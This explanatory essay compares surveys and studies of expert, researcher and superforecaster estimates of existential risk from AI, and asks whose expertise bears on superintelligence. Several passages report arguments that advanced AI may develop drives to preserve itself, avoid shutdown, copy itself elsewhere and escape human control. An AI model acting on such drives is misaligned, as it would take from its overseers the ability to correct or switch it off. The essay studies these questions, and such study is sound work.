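In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and several research institutes, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Bensinger first asked how likely it was that the future would be far less valuable than it could have been because too little technical research was done on AI safety. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them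 wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

The answers varied greatly by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the median answer was 70% among MIRI's staff and 26% among respondents who named any other employer. Bensinger had overestimated how alarmed his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to roughly the outcome in his question about too little research. Of the 19 respondents whose answers could test the prediction, 11 (58%) gave more than 10%.

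Another survey from the same year, with 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations, found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. That question covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so it should have produced higher numbers than Bensinger's. One likely reason it didn't is that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The format may also have mattered, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made a low answer seem normal.

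### Superforecasters are far less worried

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated various risks to humanity. The two groups disagreed widely. The middle 90% of all their estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

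The institute then tried to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

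### Which figures can be compared?

| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 655 AI researchers (ESPAI, 2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| 59 safety leaders (summit, 2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 44 specialists (Bensinger, 2021) | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems don't do what people wanted | None | 30% | 40% |
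| 75 specialists (another survey, 2021) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% | 23% |
| 11 concerned experts (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% | Not given |
| 11 sceptics (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% | Not given |

The best comparison of specialists with other researchers is between the summit and ESPAI. The summit leaders' median is five times the ESPAI median, but their mean is only about 2.4 times the ESPAI mean, because a minority of ordinary researchers are also very worried.

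Even this comparison is rough. The summit's question covered every possible cause, which would tend to raise the answers, but only a 74-year period, which would lower them. The leaders also answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents, and ordinary researchers may have become more worried in that time too.

Bensinger's figures measure something different from ESPAI's. As one of his respondents pointed out, a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible. Someone might therefore give a high probability without expecting anything that ESPAI's respondents would call a disaster.

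The figures from the concerned and sceptical groups in Rosenberg's study are directly comparable, since both groups answered the same question at the same time. But the organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% does not show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are. The sceptics' very low estimates also need some caution, because the "1 in X" experiment strongly suggested that such estimates depend on the format of the question.

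### Do sceptics know the arguments?

The gap could exist because most AI researchers have never studied the case for existential risk. Roman Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) is one of the highest on record, makes this claim in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He writes that many commentators seem completely unaware of the literature and that others have seen only weak versions of the arguments.

Field tested the idea by asking the 111 respondents how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. These are the results for seven of the concepts.

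| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method | 2% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI pursue what people want | 33% |
| Markov random fields | A kind of statistical model | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Training a model to make few errors on known examples | 43% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise AI more capable than themselves | 58% |
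| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field's abstract overstates the ignorance by saying that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Field's results section explains that 21% is the share who said they knew the concept well or fairly well. If 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

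Many AI researchers evidently don't know the vocabulary of AI safety. But more than two in five also had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and the safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. People in any specialised field tend not to know each other's terms.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

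Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that somebody can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The first group tended to know less about safety concepts and to want AGI built sooner.

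The clusters are loose, however. Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant, which allows for many people with mixed views. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity is associated with only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlations fit equally well with concern leading to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, yet about half expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

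*Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) is a more direct test, because Vael Gates explained the arguments before asking people what they thought of them. In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, almost all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. They heard the alignment argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Later, most heard the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

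At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 interviewees called the alignment argument valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. About 41% of all the interviewees had heard of it, so roughly 25 of the 40 who knew of alignment accepted the argument, compared with 30 of the 57 who did not. The difference is modest, which suggests that many researchers who don't know the literature find its main argument plausible when someone explains it.

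The true acceptance rate in the field may be lower. Gates reported a very low response rate, which favoured friendly people, although the invitation did not mention AI safety. An interviewee who accepted the argument at one point and later rejected it still counted as accepting it. Gates also argued back, so some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness.

Two other results suggest that ignorance doesn't explain the whole gap. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with the safety leaders' 25%. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. The sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well, but still put the risk at about one in 800.

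### Does hearing the arguments change people's minds?

Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase could have been due to chance.

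This was a weak test. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and they spent less than five minutes on it. Only a large effect would have shown up in groups that small.

Scott Alexander had run a much larger experiment in 2016, which he reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He asked readers to read one of five long essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four made the case for AI risk. The fifth, about whether people live in a simulation, was a control. More than 3,600 people took part.

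Average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and readers of the four AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the control group. None of the four was clearly more persuasive. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained. Concern rose by 0.8 points among people who had known only a little about the subject, which Alexander did not consider very different from the average.

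The control group makes this the best evidence that arguments can raise concern, but his readers were not typical. About 60% already knew the debate fairly well, and many presumably liked and trusted him. A commenter pointed out that readers could easily guess which essays were meant to persuade them and might have given higher answers to be polite. About 35% of participants did not return for the second survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

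The newest evidence comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then put common objections to him for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

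The mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because respondents chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range.

| How much they already knew | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer |
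|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One other person had known nothing at all. This pattern fits the idea that arguments mainly affect people who have not heard them before. But only ten people called themselves experts, and just two of them changed their answer. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject were not significantly more worried than people who knew a little. This also counts against ignorance as an explanation, though everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

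The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk whose persuasiveness it measured. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people might have felt some pressure to report more worry afterwards, even though they answered anonymously. They measured opinions only on the night, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Confidence in the estimates rose most among people who had known only a little, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which seems more than an hour's discussion can justify.

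Five to six months after Gates's interviews with AI researchers, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports, and an effect on someone's beliefs need not mean more worry.

The experiments suggest that hearing the arguments makes people somewhat more worried, especially if the subject is new to them. The effects are small compared with the gap between 5% and 25%, and they fade in people who already have settled views. After eight weeks in Rosenberg's study, the concerned group's median had fallen by a fifth and the sceptics' had risen by a fifth, which left a gap of almost 20 percentage points. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the arguments.

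### Worried people choose to work on safety

Few people would build a career on preventing a disaster they thought had almost no chance of happening. This selection effect could produce most of the gap even if safety specialists knew nothing that other researchers didn't.

In ESPAI, one respondent in ten put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or more. Among 2,000 researchers with the same range of opinions, 200 would put the risk that high and 1,800 would put it lower. If one in ten of the worried researchers and one in ninety of the others moved into AI safety, each group would supply 20 specialists. Half of those 40 specialists would put the risk at 25% or more, so their median would roughly match the one at the summit, even though nobody had learned anything or changed their mind.

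In this example, worried researchers are nine times as likely as others to go into safety. That seems quite possible, but nobody has measured the real ratio. Other factors also affect who goes into safety. Gates asked 55 interviewees whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Many of the others said they had different research priorities, skills or positions, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

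Selection also happens within the safety field. People who think disaster is likely will probably prefer working at MIRI to working at OpenAI, which may be why the median answer in Bensinger's survey was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. Selection can also make other AI researchers look calmer than they otherwise would, because people who fear a technology are less likely to make a career of building it. Kestin and Soares mention this as a possible reason that surveys of AI researchers produce low estimates.

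None of the surveys followed people from before they chose their careers, so they can't show how much of the specialists' worry predates those careers. Alexander's readers did become more concerned than his control group, which rules out the strongest form of the selection theory, in which arguments have no effect on anyone. One of Bensinger's respondents answered about 2% to both questions, so not everyone who goes into safety has extreme views.

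Selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Yampolskiy defines scepticism about AI risk as doubt about the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", and compares it to the denial of climate change. But when people join a field because they are worried, their consensus is partly a result of who joined. Yampolskiy also concedes that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, since nobody can yet test a superintelligence.

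Yampolskiy also suspects AI researchers of a conflict of interest, because their careers and shares depend on the technology. A reader of Rosenberg's study made the opposite charge, that safety specialists have a motive to believe in the danger because, if it is real, they are some of the most important people in history. Both motives are plausible, but neither is strong evidence about who is right.

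### Different assumptions about how AI will behave

Researchers who know the arguments may still reject a premise, and Field's results by profession give some idea of which one. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
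| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The three groups almost agree that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They disagree much more about whether people could still switch it off and whether AGI is close. Many academics and engineers may therefore accept that an AI could resist its owners but doubt that it would succeed.

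The averages for safety researchers are shaky because they come from very few people, most of them from a single fellowship, which also funded the study. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people out of 111. But Field's percentages for the four professional groups fit a total of 86 people exactly, and 9.3% of 86 is eight. Every average for the safety researchers is also a whole number divided by seven, rounded to one decimal place, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. If one or two had given different answers, the averages would have changed noticeably.

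In Gates's interviews, researchers gave their reasons for rejecting the arguments. Some said that engineers would solve alignment as a normal part of making AI work, or that companies would test systems and catch mistakes before releasing them. Some said that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either, and that perfection isn't necessary. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design an AI's goals that way, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it.

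These replies assume that developers can correct their mistakes along the way, as they do with other technologies. The argument for existential risk depends on this assumption being false. Gates told interviewees that a very capable system might foresee an attempt to switch it off and copy itself elsewhere, so its developers might have only one chance to get its goals right. Whether they would succeed depends partly on engineering and partly on how carefully companies will behave under competition, which few AI researchers study.

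Some researchers accepted the arguments but were still not very worried. Seventeen interviewees thought the misuse of AI was a bigger problem, and eleven thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while Gates was conducting the interviews, which may have made nuclear war seem more pressing than usual.

Yampolskiy collected objections like these into a list with six categories. Thirteen of the objections are technical, such as that superintelligence is impossible or that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone. Others are about priorities, for example that present harms matter more. A few are ethical, including the view that people should let smarter beings win. No amount of technical knowledge would change the mind of someone who welcomes machines as humanity's successors, so the list itself suggests that ignorance isn't the only cause of scepticism.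 (The evidence here is less independent than it looks. Field based the statements in the survey on Yampolskiy's categories and on transcripts of Gates's interviews.)

### Is it a disagreement about dates?

Safety leaders expect AGI unusually soon. At the 2026 summit, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

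A broader panel of experts gave later dates that spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and by superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median expert expected it in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

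The gap between the experts and the safety leaders is somewhat larger than the 17 years between 2033 and 2050, because 2050 leaves out the experts' 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Someone with exactly the experts' median views would reach even odds overall when the chance of AGI, assuming it arrives this century, reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That falls between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts gave a 75% chance on the same assumption. The definitions also differ, since the summit's definition covers physical jobs, which several respondents said made their dates later, but the panel's sets a higher standard for office work.

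Differences over when AGI will arrive explain only a little of the disagreement about danger, however. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. In Rosenberg's study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly before the experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

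The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace people as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to take much longer to become far more capable than people in every domain. They also thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond better to the danger.

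The two groups were much closer on longer-term and less extreme harms. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included very low human well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. The superforecasters mainly doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century. They were not confident that it would turn out well, and many regarded even their own low estimates as worryingly high.

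The two groups based these forecasts on different ideas about how to predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

One reader of the study argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is strong evidence against its case. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point out that it never has. This explains why the concerned group's case is complicated, but doesn't make it more likely to be true. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical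 questions over several years, and nobody has a record of forecasting the effects of machines smarter than people.

Argument did not settle the disagreement. The participants also looked for questions, due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theory had, and the concerned group said they would worry less if no such abilities had appeared by then. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups.

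## What kind of expertise bears on superintelligence?

AI safety specialists, other AI researchers and superforecasters give very different estimates of the danger. Few readers can check all the arguments behind these estimates, so most have to decide whose judgement deserves weight. The old objection to AI-risk advocates assumes that readers should rely on the judgement of people who do AI research. Research on expertise in other fields suggests that this is only partly right.

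### Doing a field's work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as training a neural network. Interactional expertise is command of a field's language and arguments without the ability to do its work. People usually acquire it through years of conversation with specialists.

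Collins himself had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing their research. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist. Seven were unsure, and two chose Collins. An AI-risk advocate who has never published AI research may therefore still understand it well, though reading a few books is no substitute for decades among the researchers.

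People can also have contributory expertise without credentials. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, British government scientists expected radioactive caesium to affect sheep on the Cumbrian hills for about three weeks. They based this estimate on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the hills are peaty. Restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers knew things about the land and their flocks that the scientists needed but ignored.

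Nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence, because nobody has built, tested or controlled one. People have expertise only in related subjects, and must go beyond that expertise to say anything about the danger. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgement on fields where they lack competence, such as the Nobel-winning chemist Linus Pauling, who promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. These trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skills to interpret it, or both, and success in their own field can make them overconfident outside it.

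Ballantyne also points out that some questions need evidence or skills from several fields, so nobody can answer them without trespassing. How dangerous superintelligence would be is one such question. A psychiatrist who judges how neural networks learn is trespassing, as is a neural-network researcher who judges whether governments would react in time.

### How can a layperson choose?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, lists five sources of evidence for a layperson faced with experts who disagree:

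- the arguments that each side gives
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what independent authorities think of the experts, including their degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because laypeople can sometimes check them. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. No one can check a forecast of human extinction in this way, and many years without a catastrophe would not refute someone who had given it a 5% chance.

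The number of experts on each side is useful only if they reached their opinions somewhat independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that he is right, no matter how many followers he has.

No group of researchers accepts its members' views entirely uncritically, but agreement among sceptical engineers would be weaker evidence if they had mostly learned from one another that worrying about superintelligence was silly. Agreement among AI safety specialists is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field.

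Credentials don't help much in identifying experts on superintelligence, since no university awards a degree in controlling it. Arguments help more than one might expect, because a layperson who can't judge a technical premise can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. In 2015, experts assured newspaper readers that computers would not suddenly "wake up", but this didn't answer AI-risk advocates, who had not predicted that. Goldman warns, though, that a quick and confident debater may just be good at debating.

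### Experience needs feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. Despite these opposite approaches to expertise, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, however experienced or confident they are.

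Kahneman and Klein add that professionals are often expert at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor who is excellent at checking accounts may be poor at spotting fraud. So asking whether somebody is "an AI expert" is not very useful without saying which judgement they are supposed to be good at.

### Five steps in the case for risk

The argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity combines at least five judgements, which call for different training.

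| Step | Training that helps | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do now? | Machine learning; testing and measurement | Plentiful, often within hours |
| How fast will they improve? | Machine learning; forecasting; the economics of chips and energy | Real but slow |
| What goals will they acquire in training? | Machine learning, including the study of networks' inner workings; evolutionary biology; philosophy of mind | Only from systems that exist today |
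| Could people keep control of them? | Computer security; safety engineering; machine learning | Good for weak systems, none for systems that can outwit their operators |
| How would companies and governments respond? | Political science; economics; history; law | Slow, from cases that differ greatly |

Working AI researchers have the clearest advantage in judging what AI systems can do now. Somebody who trains models every day quickly learns where they fail. But Yampolskiy stresses that researchers are usually experts in only one branch of the field, such as computer vision or knowledge representation. A vision researcher may have little more experience of training language models than an informed outsider has.

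AI researchers know more than most people about which methods are promising, but they have to wait years to learn whether their forecasts about the speed of progress were right. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) expected AI to take decades to solve mathematical problems of a kind it solved within three years.

The goals of a superintelligence are harder to assess. Engineers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour rather than programming goals directly, so they must then find out what a system has learned. They can run experiments on today's models, but have to assume that the results will carry over to far more capable ones. One commenter on *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cited evolution as a precedent, since it "designed" humans to reproduce and yet people do things that reduce their reproductive fitness. Evolutionary biologists may be better able than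 programmers to judge how close that parallel is.

Computer security specialists have some of the expertise needed to judge whether people could keep control of a superintelligence, because they look for ways an intelligent opponent could defeat a system. Most engineers have a different skill, which is making systems work for people who want them to work. But security specialists have practised mainly against human opponents. If a superintelligence could permanently escape control, its first escape would be the only feedback anyone got, so no one can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgement on this question.

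Training in machine learning gives no obvious advantage in predicting how companies and governments will respond to AI. Political experts know more about institutions, but they don't forecast reliably either. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the forecasts of 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

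An invented example shows how much the later steps matter. Two people each give an 80% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century. They then estimate the chance that it would have dangerous goals, that people would lose control of it if it did, and that institutions would then fail to prevent a catastrophe. The first person answers 50% each time and the second 20%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 10% and about 0.6%.

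- First person: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%
- Second person: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64%

If machine-learning researchers proved that superintelligence would arrive, these figures would rise to 12.5% and 0.8%, and the first would still be almost sixteen times the second.

A real estimate would be more complicated, since the steps affect one another and there may be several routes to disaster. But Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study. The concerned and sceptical groups nearly agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100, but disagreed about what would happen next.

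### Who do researchers think understands the risks?

The UCL survey asked AI researchers whether computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2026 paper does not give the percentage who agreed, but it reports that the share was statistically similar in universities, firms and the public sector. The same was true of the share who thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks.

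The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices*, concluded that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing its attitudes to a lack of knowledge. It also found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but ignore social science research, which is a weakness if they are to judge how institutions would respond to superintelligence. But "the risks of AI" include software faults and biased data, which computer scientists may well understand best. Many respondents were also judging their own profession, and members of most professions would probably give a flattering answer.

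Other researchers have instead chosen experts for their work on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which panelists answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. All 272 panelists had worked professionally on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works on it, and 84% had done both. Only nine of the 227 whose type of employer is known worked at a frontier AI company. The panel's areas of expertise included the transparency of AI systems (60%) and governance failures (57%). According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included risk managers from financial services and staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

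A bank's risk manager who has never trained a model can count as an expert under these rules, and a doctoral student who has published one paper on image recognition but never thought about risk can count as one under ESPAI's. The Delphi panel probably has more relevant knowledge of control and institutions, but it has the same selection problem as AI safety specialists.

### Are AI researchers like sailors?

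One argument against deferring to AI researchers is that they are to AI risk as sailors are to global warming. Sailors know the sea well, but their work doesn't teach them how carbon dioxide traps heat. Similarly, a researcher can make an image classifier more accurate without learning what a superintelligence would do.

The comparison is unfair to AI researchers in one respect. Sailors don't make the climate, whereas AI researchers make the systems that might become dangerous, so they are more like the designers of coal-fired engines. It also assumes that there is an equivalent of climate science to turn to. Climate scientists have physical theories that they can test against measured temperatures, and AI safety specialists have nothing comparable for superintelligence. (Sailors have in fact been useful to climate science, which relies on sea temperatures taken from ships for much of its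 historical record. AI researchers who measure how today's systems behave may be useful in a similar way, even if they draw no conclusions about extinction.)

A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, made a closer comparison by asking whether an average software developer in 1970 would have had a reasonable opinion on the dangers of computer viruses and data breaches. The reader thought there were no computer security experts then, just as there are no AI safety experts now. The reader also thought people badly underestimate the harm their own work does to others, and for both reasons trusted philosophers of AI more than AI developers.

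The history supports only half of this. An average developer in 1970 probably had little to say about viruses, but experts on computer security already existed. In February of that year, a task force led by Willis Ware, an engineer who had helped build one of the first modern computers, gave the US Defense Department a report on protecting secret information in shared computers. The people who saw that danger early were technical insiders who had made a point of studying it, so the example favours specialists with technical training over both average developers and philosophers.

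### Do only builders know the limits?

Many sceptics think that people who work with AI lose their exaggerated fears of it. In 2015, Popular Science contrasted the celebrities with "people who grapple with making systems that work at all". In a comment on Alexander's essay that year, Harald K, who was working with machine learning, advised him to build a model and get a feel for the difficulties. He argued that nobody can predict future discoveries scientifically, but that "the closest you can come to knowing is trying".

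This view has some merit, because builders acquire a sense of what is hard that they can't fully put into words, and they get the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Another commenter, Adam, concluded from his own attempts to write moderately intelligent programs, and from how discoveries happen, that breakthroughs depend on experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to master new technology overnight needs to answer this objection.

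But experience with current methods can mislead people about future ones. Harald K also wrote that he didn't think anyone believed the approaches of 2015 would "just scale elegantly up". Over the following decade, developers made much of their progress by training larger neural networks on more data, though they also needed new designs. Another commenter, Peter, answered the point about unpredictable discoveries with the example of computer chips. For decades, people correctly predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip without knowing how engineers would do it.

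Builders also draw different lessons from their experience. A software developer named Joel wrote in the same discussion that many of the most destructive defects arise when a program applies a simple rule across a very large system, with consequences that the programmer didn't foresee. This made him more worried about AI, because he thought the world was full of bad programmers.

Insiders have not always been more cautious than outsiders, either. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. That same year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the field's methods would soon run into fundamental difficulties. Dreyfus was much closer to right about the next twenty years, although he had also scorned chess programs and lost to one in 1967.

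### Cowen's question about priors

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that technical knowledge settles much. In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, an extract from a Bloomberg column, he argues that people's views on AI mostly follow from their priors, the general beliefs they held beforehand, because they have little else to go on. His own priors are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that national rivalries will continue, and that "intellectuals can too easily talk themselves into pending doom". He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions and is far from the most important factor in human affairs. His critics, he says, tend to see the world as fragile and to value pure intelligence more. He then asks who is an expert on which set of priors is more realistic.

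It is a good question, because several of Cowen's priors concern the last step of the argument, where computer scientists have no special knowledge. A historian could say how earlier societies coped with new technology, and an economist could say when decentralised systems recover from shocks. But neither could say whether a superintelligence would be another upheaval of the same kind, which is what the two sides disagree about. Some of the priors are also claims about intelligence that an economist is no better qualified to judge than a computer scientist.

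Cowen suggests that national security specialists, who deal with serious dangers all the time, are an overlooked group of experts. He asks how many have resigned to warn the world about AI, and says he has not seen a flood of protests. Their silence would be good evidence if they had studied superintelligence and found little to fear. But they would also be silent if they had not studied it, or if they had raised concerns in private, as officials usually do. Resignation is also a strange test, since an official who feared AI might think a government post is the best place to do something about it.

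### Biased insiders and ignorant outsiders

Alexander was willing to hear either that worried AI researchers are biased or that worried outsiders are ignorant. But he said anyone who made both charges had "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

A commenter, Steve Johnson, replied that the two charges are independent and may both be true. He is right about the logic, since two witnesses to an accident can both be unreliable, one because he is the driver's brother and the other because she was looking the other way. Johnson thought that nobody was an expert on AI in the relevant sense, because nobody could define intelligence.

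If both witnesses are unreliable, though, the court has learned nothing about who caused the accident, and it can't conclude that nobody was hurt. Likewise, someone who discounts both worried insiders and worried outsiders has a reason to ignore their alarm, but still has no reason to feel safe. Another commenter observed that someone who gives no weight to anyone else's opinion is relying entirely on their own.

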